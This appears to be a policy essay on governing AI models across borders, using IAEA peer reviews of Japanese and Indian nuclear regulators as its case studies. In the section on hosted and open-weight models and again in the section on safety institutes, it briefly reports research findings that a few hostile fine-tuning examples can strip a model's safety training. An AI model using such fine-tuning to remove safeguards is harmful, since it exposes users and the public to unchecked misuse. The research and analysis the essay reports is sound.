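# AI models across borders and the limits of independent national regulators: lessons from nuclear peer review

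## Outside checks on nuclear regulators and the spread of AI models across borders

Each country's regulator licenses and inspects the nuclear power plants on its territory and can order their operators to shut them down, even if foreign companies built them. South Korean companies built the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, for example, but the Emirati regulator licensed it. Officials from other countries also examine the regulators themselves, in what is called peer review. When a government asks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safety standards, assembles a team of foreign regulators to judge whether the host's regulator is competent and free of improper influence.

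An AI model, the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT, is not tied to one place as a nuclear plant is. A company can build a model in one country and have users in most others within days, and most of those countries' governments have little or no authority over the company. No international body examines the national offices that oversee AI.

This leaves two problems that people easily confuse. The first is that a regulator free of improper influence may still have no power over a developer abroad. The second is that no outsider may be checking whether the regulator is free of improper influence. Solving one does little to solve the other. A treaty giving regulators power over foreign developers would not help a country whose regulator does what industry wants. Nor would a favorable peer review give an honest regulator any new power abroad.

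### Independence in law and in practice

The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* requires governments to keep the regulator functionally separate from any body whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence its decisions, which in practice means the companies that own the plants and the ministries that promote nuclear power. A regulator is independent if it is free, in law and in daily work, to decide on safety without pressure from either. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it should oversee. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in 1971. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) restates his central argument that regulated companies have both the motive and the resources to shape what the regulator does.

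A regulator's legal independence is fairly easy to measure through desk research. Gilardi and Maggetti look at how long the agency's head serves, who appoints and can dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn the agency's decisions, and whether its budget comes from the government or fees. Measuring independence in practice takes more investigation. Their indicators include how often people move between the agency and industry or politics, how often the agency is in contact with either, and how much outsiders influence its budget and rulings.

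Regulators' legal independence from politicians often differs from their independence in practice. Across 16 European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition, Gilardi and Maggetti found only a weak and statistically non-significant link between the two. Legal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in practical independence. With so few cases, the margin of error is wide enough to be consistent with a strong link or none, and none of the 16 oversees nuclear plants. Individual cases are clearer evidence of a gap. Sweden's finance regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's seemed freer than its statute would suggest.

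Nuclear specialists had drawn a similar distinction earlier. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, says that the basic principles must be in the legal framework and be followed up through systematic quality management of the regulator's work. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the IAEA reviewed its safety requirements, found no significant weakness and made only a few amendments. The agency was judging its own rules, so its finding deserves some caution, but it fits the view that sound rules do not guarantee that regulators will act well.

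Outside reviews are useful because finding out how a country's nuclear regulator behaves usually means going there and asking, whereas anyone can read its nuclear law from abroad. Even the IAEA, which has an internal regulator for its laboratories' use of radiation, has hosted such a review. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, the reviewers advised the agency to consider formalising the arrangements that keep that regulator independent.

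### The IAEA's two jobs

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" often mix two kinds of work that Article III of the IAEA's Statute authorises separately. The first is running safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material and equipment do not serve a military purpose. The second is writing safety standards to protect health and limit danger to life and property. Except in projects the agency itself supplies, the Statute alone lets it apply safeguards or safety standards to a country's own activities only if that country asks.

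The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons changed this for safeguards. It obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material, as an IAEA booklet explains. Inspectors measure quantities on site and also use environmental samples and satellite images. If the agency's 35-country Board of Governors believes a state is in breach, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency can go no further by itself, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out. Gaps remain because the most intrusive inspections depend on an additional protocol that states may decline to sign.

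Outside review of nuclear safety regulation has remained voluntary. Through the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), a country can ask experts from other member states to compare its regulatory system with the agency's safety standards and make recommendations, within a scope agreed beforehand. The IAEA counts more than 100 of these missions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty, requires states to report to one another on their nuclear power plants, but not to host a mission.

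| | Safeguards | Safety reviews of regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has a state diverted nuclear material to weapons? | Is a state's regulator fit for its work? |
| Who examines | IAEA inspectors | Experts from other member states, in a team the IAEA organises |
| Basis | Agreements that a treaty makes mandatory for most states | The host government's request |
| Strongest outcome | Referral to the UN Security Council | Recommendations and a follow-up visit |

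When people propose an IAEA for AI, they usually have safeguards in mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the safeguards regime the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. The headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) also draws the comparison with weapons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) merges safeguards with the IAEA's nuclear safety work, which it describes as "rigorous inspections" combined with technical assistance, although the safety convention it cites works by peer review. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risks with independent, credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His request would fit either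 role, since such oversight could mean inspecting developers or examining the governments that supervise them.

Confusing safeguards with peer review matters because the usual objection to the nuclear analogy applies mainly to safeguards. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and notes critics' complaint that AI is digital and hard to detect. An inspector cannot weigh software the way one can weigh plutonium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that developing the most advanced models takes physical resources, namely very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. This dispute is about whether an inspector would find anything to count, which peer reviewers don't need to do. They read laws, question staff and ask how the regulator reached its decisions,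 and they could do the same at an office that oversees AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* also contrasts two designs for an international AI body. One would monitor companies and their facilities, as the paper says the IAEA does. The other would certify whole jurisdictions. The IAEA's safety reviews already come close to examining jurisdictions, but they produce recommendations, not certificates.

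### Hosted and open-weight models

A national regulator's power over a foreign model depends a good deal on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet, either directly or through other companies' products. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the key difference for regulators is that users of an open-weight model no longer depend on the provider. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on ordinary consumer hardware, away from any monitoring a cloud company might do. A developer can also release a model both ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and also offered it as a chatbot on its own servers.

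The home state is the country where a model's developer is based, and a receiving state is a country where people use the model. The most advanced models have few home states. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15% in China. These figures cover chips rather than companies, but the leading developers cluster in the same two countries. Gomes also cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI relies on. Most governments are therefore normally in the position of a receiving state, and many could not easily have a large model run on their own soil.

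### What a regulator needs besides independence

The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) concludes from an OECD survey of 48 regulators that independence is a means of delivering services well. A safety regulator also needs jurisdiction (legal authority over the company or the activity), information about how the product was made and how it behaves, enough expertise to understand that information, and sanctions it can carry out. A nuclear regulator with an adequate law and budget can have all four. A state that receives an AI model from abroad loses different ones depending on how the model is released.

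| | Hosted model from abroad | Open-weight model from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Over the service offered to residents, if the law extends that far; weak in practice if the provider has no local office or assets | Over domestic organisations that run the model; little over the developer |
| Information | Results of outside tests, and whatever the provider hands over; weights, training records and logs of use stay abroad | The weights themselves; training records stay abroad, and no central log of use exists |
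| Expertise | The state must build or borrow it, and can test only through the provider's interface | The state must build or borrow it, and needs computers that can run the model |
| Sanctions | Fines, if it can collect them, or blocking the service | Penalties for domestic users; no way to recall copies |

A state cannot inspect the inside of a model hosted abroad, but it has a service it can shut off. If it persuades the provider to fix a fault, the fix can reach every user at once. With open weights, the state's experts can examine the model as thoroughly as their skills and computers permit, but even a fully cooperative developer cannot repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Borders do not cause a lack of expertise, which many governments also face with domestic models.

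Blocking also deprives residents of a useful service along with a risky one, and some will get round it. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes use into places where nobody can observe it, and cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns workplace bans and combines suspicion with proof, so it is weak evidence of how a national ban would fare. It does suggest that prohibition alone will not stop people using a tool they find useful.

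Hosted and downloadable models are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Some providers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them, or train them further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024, in work that Gomes describes, that ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20 in total, were enough to undermine the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model. The provider can still close such an account or stop offering fine-tuning, but no one can similarly stop a user from fine-tuning a downloaded copy.

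### Fallout crosses borders too

Radiation crosses borders, as AI models do. In 1986, detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up fallout from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, before the Soviet government had told other countries of the accident. Governments responded with treaties on early warning and mutual assistance but did not put reactors under an international regulator. The IAEA still describes nuclear safety as a national responsibility. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* likewise notes that national bodies keep control of domestic nuclear safety and plant operations.

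Harm that crosses borders does not by itself make national regulation unworkable. A country downwind of a foreign reactor, like a state that receives an AI model from abroad, bears part of the risk but has no authority over the source. Austria cannot license or close a Czech reactor, but it can consider foreign experts' assessments of the Czech regulator. Such outside checks partly make up for the authority that neighbours lack.

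Peer review can substitute for direct foreign oversight of a nuclear plant only because some regulator has full power over the plant. For AI, that would have to be a regulator in the developer's home state, with authority over the developer and the will to use it. If the home state has given no office that authority, foreign reviewers could report the gap but would have no working regulator to improve. Even a strong home regulator loses most of its control over an open-weight model once the developer publishes the weights, so its work, and any review of that work, would have to concentrate on the period before release.

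The government offices that know most about advanced models are often not regulators. AI safety institutes test these models and study their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Britain set up the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The United States has a counterpart, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and since renamed, and several countries' institutes belong to an international network that works on testing methods. The EU AI Office also takes part in the network but, unusually, enforces binding rules on general-purpose models. An institute can offer a government expertise and, where a developer agrees to share a model before release, information. The British institute found that a few dozen training examples can strip the safeguards from a model within minutes, and Gomes uses this result to argue that current protections against tampering are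 inadequate. The institute has no power to make a developer respond to such a finding, though a regulator could act on it.

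## Japan's nuclear regulator: the peer reviews of 2007 and 2016

In June 2007 a team of foreign regulators reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and judged it effectively independent. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, a parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that the power industry had captured NISA. Japan replaced the agency with a new one, and foreign reviewers came back in 2016, 2020 and 2026. Japan is an unusual case because an investigation with much stronger powers later tested the peer reviewers' conclusions.

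### The steps of a mission

An IRRS mission begins when the host government requests it and agrees the scope. Only European Union members have to invite reviews of this kind. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the Japanese government asked for a review covering nuclear power plants only. The review left out radiation protection, and NISA asked the team to also look at its public information work.

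The host then assesses itself. Its officials answer a questionnaire based on the IAEA's safety standards and send the answers to the reviewers, along with the country's laws, guides and internal documents. A small team visits to check that the self-assessment is complete and to pick topics for the main mission. In Japan three outside experts and two IAEA staff members did this over four days in February 2007. To give the main team "sufficient contact with reality", they proposed that it meet power companies, local governments, non-governmental organisations and others outside NISA who could confirm what its officials had said. In their account of the main mission, the reviewers mention talks with the industry and with other government bodies, but none with local governments or non-governmental organisations.

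Ten senior regulators from nine countries carried out the main mission from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led the team. They interviewed officials, mostly at NISA's headquarters in Tokyo, and watched NISA inspectors work at a power plant. They covered eight areas, from legislation to NISA's internal management. On the last day they presented their conclusions and handed over draft notes, and the IAEA issued the final report that December.

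Reviewers make three kinds of findings: recommendations where something falls short of a safety standard, suggestions where they see room for improvement, and good practices that other countries could copy. They print the relevant passage of the standards beside each finding. The IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by the number of findings.

Some years later the host can ask for a follow-up mission, in which reviewers mark each earlier finding as closed or still open. This is the only stage at which outsiders check whether the advice had any effect, and like the first mission, it happens only at the host's request.

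The IAEA describes an IRRS mission as a way for regulators to learn from one another, and as "neither an inspection nor an audit". The reviewers work from what the host shows them. They cannot compel anyone to produce a document or answer a question, and the host can decline their advice.

### How the 2007 team judged NISA's independence

Japan established NISA in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and attached it to the ministry's energy agency. Both METI and the energy agency set energy policy and promoted nuclear power. The METI minister delegated NISA's powers to it and also signed the licences for nuclear plants.

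The IAEA standard of the time required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes nuclear technology or runs nuclear plants. In their chapter on legislative and governmental responsibilities, the reviewers concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency and so met the standard. They reasoned that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and that METI had based its strategic plan on that priority. They added only a suggestion that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly.

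This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the conclusion covers only the energy agency, although the standard applies to any body that promotes nuclear power. The reviewers had just written that METI also promoted it, and METI's minister had the final say over licences. Second, both grounds concern what the minister and the ministry were supposed to do. The reviewers gave no example of NISA or the minister putting safety ahead of the ministry's energy policy.

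The 2007 reviewers collected evidence on the movement of staff, one of Gilardi and Maggetti's signs of practical independence. They found that NISA had two main groups of staff. One group had joined METI from university and expected to work in several of its departments during their careers. The other had come in mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor manufacturers and plant operators. Government rules required staff to change posts every two to three years, so many of the officials who regulated nuclear power could expect to return to other parts of METI, the ministry that promoted it. The reviewers saw this rotation as a threat to NISA's expertise and continuity, so they suggested different rotation patterns. They did not discuss how it might affect an official's willingness to oppose the ministry.

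The reviewers were more critical of how Japan had divided the work. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a council in the Cabinet Office, supervised NISA, repeated its reviews of licence applications, and wrote the guides that NISA used as licensing criteria. A third body carried out some of the inspections. The reviewers found that responsibilities "seem intertwined" and recommended, as one of their high priorities, that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission, especially in writing safety guides. This was a sound criticism of confusion between the safety bodies, but it did not address pressure from outside them.

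The reviewers might have learned more about independence from the double check on licences. They reported that the bodies involved had always reached consensus and that no conflicting positions had emerged so far. This could mean that the bodies worked together well or that those doing the second check rarely challenged the first, and the reviewers did not say which.

### Relations with the industry

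NISA ran what it called a relationship management programme, which the reviewers praised as a good practice that "reflects best practice". The programme included hearings, newsletters and a cable television channel for the public. It also covered the power companies that NISA regulated. NISA's director general met their presidents, and inspectors carried a pocket handbook of ten rules meant to promote trust with plant staff.

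Where the reviewers had doubts about NISA's relations with the operators, they thought the agency was too domineering. They had the impression that it tended to direct and overrule the operators instead of listening to them, and they suggested that its staff build more trust with them.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which reported to Japan's parliament, the Diet, in July 2012, came close to the opposite conclusion. It blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the companies had used their greater expertise and their lobbying to delay or weaken new rules, and that the regulators had left safety measures voluntary. The commission called this regulatory capture and also criticised NISA's position inside METI.

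The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The reviewers noted that NISA made many detailed decisions for the operators. A regulator can be strict about small technical matters and still give way when a new rule would be expensive or embarrass the industry. A week of interviews would more easily reveal the strictness, because companies complain openly about it, while neither the companies nor the regulator has a reason to mention the concessions.

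The reviewers were also applying the standard as written. It called for a relationship between regulator and operator that was frank, open and yet formal, based on mutual understanding and respect. Regulators depend on operators for much of their information, so good relations have a safety purpose. But the standard gave the reviewers little help in telling good relations from overly close ones.

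### Advice that brought no follow-up

The 2007 reviewers were much more critical of the daily work of regulation. NISA's inspectors could generally enter a plant at any time, but by law they could inspect it, interview staff and request information only during set periods. Outside those periods, they relied in some cases on what the reviewers called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended that inspectors be authorized to inspect at any time. They also asked for a clearer legal basis for shutting down a badly run plant, since the existing law was clear only about faulty equipment.

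The reviewers noticed that Japan was slow to learn from incidents abroad. These incidents had usually led to no countermeasures, and in some cases officials acted only after similar problems appeared in Japan. They recommended that NISA use its inspections to make sure that operators learned from other plants, including foreign ones.

The 2007 reviewers were milder about a weakness that proved critical. Japan had no legal requirements for accidents more severe than those a plant is designed to withstand, because officials considered the preventive measures sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at the urging of the regulator, NISA. The reviewers only suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach. In March 2011 a tsunami came over the defences at Fukushima Daiichi and knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors, and three melted down.

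The reviewers also wrote that some past cases had involved planned cover-ups by operators, and that whistleblowers had revealed falsified data at TEPCO. Yet they praised METI's order for an industry-wide investigation as successful fact-finding. They also passed on NISA's statement, which nobody outside the agency had checked for them, that it had seen no sign of cover-ups since it improved its inspections.

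The 2007 mission "was not followed up", according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), so no outsiders checked before the accident what Japan had done about the recommendations. The next team to visit, in January 2016, found the legal framework for inspections needlessly complex, as the 2007 team had, and the approach to inspection "essentially the same 9 years later".

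### The reviews of the new regulator

By the 2016 review, Japan had a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), set up in 2012. It answers to the environment ministry instead of METI. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's approval. The NRA submits its own budget proposal to the finance ministry, and the bodies that promote nuclear power have no part in approving it. The founding law also bars NRA staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, but this rule was to take full effect only after a five-year transition, which had not ended when the reviewers came.

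The 2016 mission was larger than the first. Nineteen regulators from 17 countries spent 12 days reviewing almost everything the NRA regulates, although the agreed scope left out medical uses, transport, emergency planning outside the plants and the current work at the Fukushima site. The team concluded that the law gave the NRA the means to act independently. It also concluded that the NRA had shown independence in practice, and cited its openness and some of its regulatory actions as evidence.

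The 2016 team had stronger evidence for this conclusion than the 2007 team. The NRA made its regulatory decisions in public meetings and published the material, apart from security and commercial secrets. After repeated compliance failures at the Monju fast reactor, it had also recommended that the science ministry replace the operator, the government's own Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

The reviewers still found weaknesses that bear on the NRA's independence. They said a regulator needs competent staff to make independent decisions, and the NRA had told them it lacked enough qualified people. Many of its employees had worked for the previous regulator. The NRA also relied for research on two bodies it regulated, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and a radiological institute. The agency had separated its research for the NRA from the activities the NRA oversees, but the institute could not fully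 do so.

The team bluntly criticised the inspection system. The law still prescribed the frequency and content of most inspections, and the NRA could carry out one type only after the operator applied for it. Resident inspectors went into the plants almost daily under agreements with the operators, but these visits did not legally count as inspections. If an inspector noticed a problem during a visit, the commission or a senior official had to authorise an inspection to deal with it. New inspectors did up to two years of supervised work on site, followed by only five or eight days of formal training.

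The reviewers saw some of the effects in a power plant's control room, where inspectors checked the indicators on their list but paid no attention to numerous alarms or to what the operators were doing. The team recommended that the government simplify the inspection system, give inspectors a formal right of access at any time and allow decisions about extra inspections at the lowest possible level.

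This time the Diet changed the law. On 7 April 2017, about 15 months after the mission, it revised the Reactor Regulation Act, the main law on nuclear facilities. India, by comparison, took ten years to turn its reviewers' advice on independence into law. The Japanese revision gave inspectors free access at any time and allowed the NRA to replace its checklists with a system modelled on the American one. The NRA sent staff to the United States for training and introduced the new methods over about two years.

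A follow-up team visited in January 2020 and closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from 2016, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). One of the closed recommendations concerned inspections. Inspectors had begun making unannounced visits, and new inspectors now had to complete a two-year training programme.

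| | 2007 | 2016 | 2020 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NISA | NRA | NRA |
| Team | 10 regulators from 9 countries | 19 regulators from 17 countries | 12 regulators from 11 countries |
| Scope | Nuclear power plants | Most activities the NRA regulates | The same, with transport added |
| Independence | Effectively independent of the energy agency; the law could be clearer | Independent in law and in practice | No new findings |
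| Inspectors' access to plants | Give them authority to inspect at any time | Give them a formal right of access at any time | Closed, after the change in the law |

The team closed the inspection recommendation before Japan had finished the work, on the basis of progress made and confidence that Japan would complete the rest. The new system was still on trial and due to start fully that April, and the NRA had not yet drawn up detailed annual inspection plans. Five of the 12 regulators on the team had also served in 2016, so they knew the system well but were partly judging how Japan had responded to their own advice.

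Discussions during the 2020 visit suggest that Japan's regulators had become warier of the industry than their foreign colleagues were. NRA officials said the Japanese public was very sensitive to any sign of close contact between regulators and operators. They asked how regulators in other countries stayed independent when operators trained or seconded regulatory staff. The reviewers answered that frequent contact, both formal and informal, was good for safety. They recommended using operators' training courses, provided that staff who took them did not oversee the same company for two or three years.

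Their advice had some basis, since the NRA was short of people with experience of running plants, and some operators had told the 2016 team that their many meetings with the NRA were not an effective way to settle issues. But reviewers had given NISA much the same advice.

A further mission took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). In March, Japan's ambassador, Kaifu Atsushi (2026), told the IAEA's board in his statement on the *Nuclear Safety Review 2026* that the mission had observed a highly independent regulator. He was speaking for the government under review, two months before the IAEA sent its report.

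### Did the 2007 review fail, or did Japan ignore it?

The 2007 review failed to assess NISA's independence correctly. The reviewers applied a standard that covered independence and had relevant facts, but they reached a conclusion that the parliamentary inquiry contradicted five years later. They could have recognized the problem without predicting a tsunami, because NISA's officials made their careers in a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

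The review's limited scope does not excuse this. Japan had confined it to power plants, but that still included NISA's independence, its inspectors' powers and its approach to severe accidents. The review's narrow method matters more, because the reviewers had only six days in Japan and relied on what their hosts told them. The parliamentary inquiry interviewed more than 1,100 people over some 900 hours, and could ask the Diet to use its powers to obtain evidence. According to the inquiry, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and NISA had given no specific instructions to deal with the risk. The reviewers arrived the next year and did not discuss this danger in their chapters on licensing and plant safety. A team that cannot demand internal files is unlikely to discover something like that unless an official volunteers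 it.

Reviewers recommended free access for inspectors in 2007 and again, in similar terms, in 2016. They were right, but Japan did little about the first recommendation, and only the second led to a new law. By 2016 the accident had shown the harm weak regulation could do, and the regulator itself wanted the change. While preparing for the 2016 mission, the NRA had already concluded that its inspection law was too complex and had begun thinking about reform. The recommendation was therefore not the only cause of the new law, though the NRA's self-assessment was itself part of the review procedure. The outside backing probably also made it easier to persuade the government and the Diet.

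Better access for inspectors would probably not have prevented the accident, because the plant's main weakness lay in the rules themselves, not in a breach that an inspector could have caught. Binding rules on severe accidents might have made a difference, but the reviewers had given NISA only a mild suggestion on that subject. Japan could have followed all of their advice and still been badly prepared.

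A favorable finding on independence therefore deserves less weight than a specific criticism of a law, because it depends on what a small team saw and heard in a few days. The 2016 verdict on the NRA rests on better institutions and more open decisions than the 2007 verdict on NISA did. But no inquiry with legal powers has tested it since, and the follow-up team recorded no new findings on independence.

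The IAEA's internal regulator is part of the agency's own staff, so it works inside the body it regulates, much as NISA worked inside METI. World Nuclear News reported in October 2024 that ten regulators from ten countries had just reviewed this arrangement at the request of the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi. By the IAEA's own account, they found the system well established but called for a review of whether the regulator had enough staff and money. Their advice on formalising the arrangement referred to "continued regulatory independence", which implies that they thought the regulator was already independent. The 2007 team had told Japan much the same thing, that NISA was independent in practice and that the law could make this clearer. The IAEA's laboratories cannot cause an accident on the scale of Fukushima, so the stakes there are far lower. Still, in both cases the reviewers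 accepted that a regulator could be independent of the organisation that housed it, and mainly asked for that independence to be better documented. Reviewers of an AI office inside a ministry that promotes the AI industry would also have to judge whether the office could be independent of the ministry.

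## India's nuclear regulator: ten years from recommendation to law

Unlike the 2007 team in Japan, the foreign reviewers who visited India in 2015 objected to the regulator's ties to the body that promotes nuclear power, and recommended that the government change those ties by law. In December 2025, India's parliament passed a law that gives the regulator a stronger legal basis but leaves much of the power over it with the officials who run the country's nuclear programme.

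### A board created by government order

India's Atomic Energy Act of 1962 covered both the promotion and the regulation of nuclear energy. In 1983 the government set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) by executive order under the act. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to India* (2015), the board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, which makes India's nuclear policy. The commission also oversaw the nuclear industry through the Department of Atomic Energy, whose companies, chiefly the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, run the country's plants.

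The board had substantial powers. It licensed plants and issued binding safety codes, and its only task was safety regulation. But the government had created the board by order and could presumably have changed its role the same way, without a vote in parliament.

The 1983 order also sent appeals against the board's decisions to the commission, whose ruling was to be final. In practice, people could still go to court. The High Court and then the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the board's decision on commissioning the Kudankulam plant, and both upheld the board.

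Indian institutions had seen the weakness in the board's legal position before foreign reviewers came. In 2011 the Department of Atomic Energy itself drafted a bill to create a separate regulator, the Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority, with its own statute. In 2012 the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, reported on the board, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee also examined it. The 2015 reviewers noted that both had said India needed a legally independent regulator established by law. The bill had not passed by the 2014 election, so it lapsed with the old parliament, and the government would have had to reintroduce it.

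### The 2015 recommendation

From 16 to 27 March 2015, eleven regulators from nine countries, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator, reviewed the board. Their mission covered only nuclear power plants. They recommended that the government "embed in law" the board as an independent regulator, separated from bodies whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence its decisions. India could give the board a statute without separating it from the commission and the department, but that would meet only part of the recommendation.

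The reviewers were more positive about how the board worked in practice. They wrote that they had noticed no instance of anyone compromising its independence. Their evidence included meetings with the commission's chair, who said the commission did not influence or supervise regulatory decisions, and with the head of the Nuclear Power Corporation, who said much the same. These two men led the organisations most likely to put pressure on the board, so their assurances are weak evidence that it faced none.

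According to a later chapter of the same report, staff of the Nuclear Power Corporation sat as full members on the committees that made the board's safety decisions, including the top committee for operating plants. The committees decided mainly by consensus, so the company took part in decisions about its own plants. The reviewers wanted the board to make clear that outside members could only provide information.

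The reviewers also saw several possible conflicts of interest. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, a government laboratory, gave technical advice to both the board and the plant operators. An agreement barred any expert from working for both sides at once, but the reviewers thought it relied heavily on managers' integrity. The board replied that the experts were free to challenge its decisions because the laboratory was at a distance from them. The board also hired people from the operators and treated their first two years of training as a cooling-off period, but had no formal policy on this. The reviewers' second recommendation on independence was that the board review these arrangements.

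### What the government told parliament

The reviewers had praised the board's practice but criticised its legal position, so the government could quote the report in its own favour. In one reply published by the Parliament of India, the government reported both that the board was functionally independent and that India should put this independence into law. In another answer, *Independent Nuclear Safety Authority*, the minister Jitendra Singh said that the board was functionally independent of the government and of the facilities it regulated, and cited the mission in support.

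This overstated the reviewers' confidence in the board's independence. They had accepted that the board was functionally independent, but warned that the commission's authority over both the board and the industry could compromise that independence.

The government proposed a new bill for a separate authority in 2016, had a committee re-examine it in 2017 and then withdrew it. In 2020 it set up another committee to find a different approach. That committee proposed amending the 1962 act to make the existing board a statutory body.

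### The 2022 follow-up

When Jammal returned with six other regulators in June 2022, India still had no new law. The team closed 11 of the 13 recommendations from 2015, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to India* (2022), but left open the one on setting the board's independence in law. The government had not published the proposed amendment, and the reviewers could not examine it in detail. They thought a statutory regulator would go a long way towards effective independence, but could not tell whether this proposal would be enough.

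The reviewers were also concerned that the Department of Atomic Energy handled the board's budget, accounts and parliamentary work. A committee under the commission's secretary was still considering a written arrangement to confirm that the department did not interfere. Their other concern was that appeals still went to the commission. Officials assured them that such appeals would not weaken the safety content of a decision, but the team could not establish how far the commission's powers went.

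The team was more lenient elsewhere. It closed a recommendation that the government publish a national safety policy, although the government had not yet signed the draft it received in August 2021. It also closed the recommendation on the board's dealings with operators. The board had created a separate inspection directorate, inspected plants more often and required outside committee members to declare that they had no conflict of interest. In explaining this decision, the reviewers did not say whether company staff still helped make the committees' decisions, which had been one of the main complaints in 2015.

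After the visit, the AERB said the team had acknowledged that the board had acted on all the recommendations and suggestions. That may be fair to the board, since it could not pass a law for itself. But anyone who read only this statement could have missed that the most important recommendation was still open.

### What the 2025 act changed

The government introduced the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Bill on 15 December 2025. Both houses passed it within days, and the official gazette published the act on 21 December, according to Chambers and Partners' *Nuclear Energy Act Transforming India's Nuclear Energy Landscape*. The government decides when the act takes effect and can set different dates for different provisions.

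The act replaces the 1962 law and gives the board statutory recognition. This deals with the first part of the 2015 recommendation, because a government that wants to abolish the board or rewrite its basic functions must now go to parliament.

The act does much less to separate the board from the rest of the nuclear establishment. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, a summary by an Indian non-profit, the central government chooses a chairperson, one other full-time member and up to seven part-time members on the advice of a selection committee set up by the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's influence looks stronger still in the Government of India's *SHANTI Act* (2025), which defines "Central Government" as the Department of Atomic Energy. The department that oversees the state's nuclear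 companies therefore appears to appoint the people who regulate them.

The chairperson and the other full-time member must be eminent in nuclear energy, which should ensure that they understand the technology. But until now only government bodies and government companies could run nuclear plants in India, so many qualified candidates will have spent their careers working for them. Members serve three years, and the government can extend their terms by up to three more. A member who hopes for an extension has some reason to avoid upsetting the department.

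The appeals process has changed more. Under the 1983 order, the Atomic Energy Commission in effect had the final word, and challengers could not appeal outside the nuclear establishment. Appeals now go first to a new Atomic Energy Redressal Advisory Council and then to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity, which is outside that establishment. But the commission's head chairs the council, and its members include the director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and the board's own chairperson, who may therefore hear appeals against the board's decisions.

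PRS Legislative Research mentions no safeguard against dismissal for the board's members and no change to the department's role in the budget, but its summary is short and may omit such clauses.

The board also shares control over plants with the government. According to *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the central government issues licences and can suspend or cancel them, including on grounds of public safety. An operator needs a separate safety authorisation from the board for any activity that may expose people to radiation, so the board can still stop an unsafe project by refusing to authorise it.

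Critics objected to the board's position while the bill was going through parliament. One, interviewed in the Deccan Herald's *SHANTI Bill new nuke law shields suppliers from disaster liability*, called the board's autonomy and independence a "troublesome aspect" of the legislation. The appointment and appeal rules partly support this criticism. The new statute is still an improvement on a government order, and the 2022 reviewers had said such a step would help.

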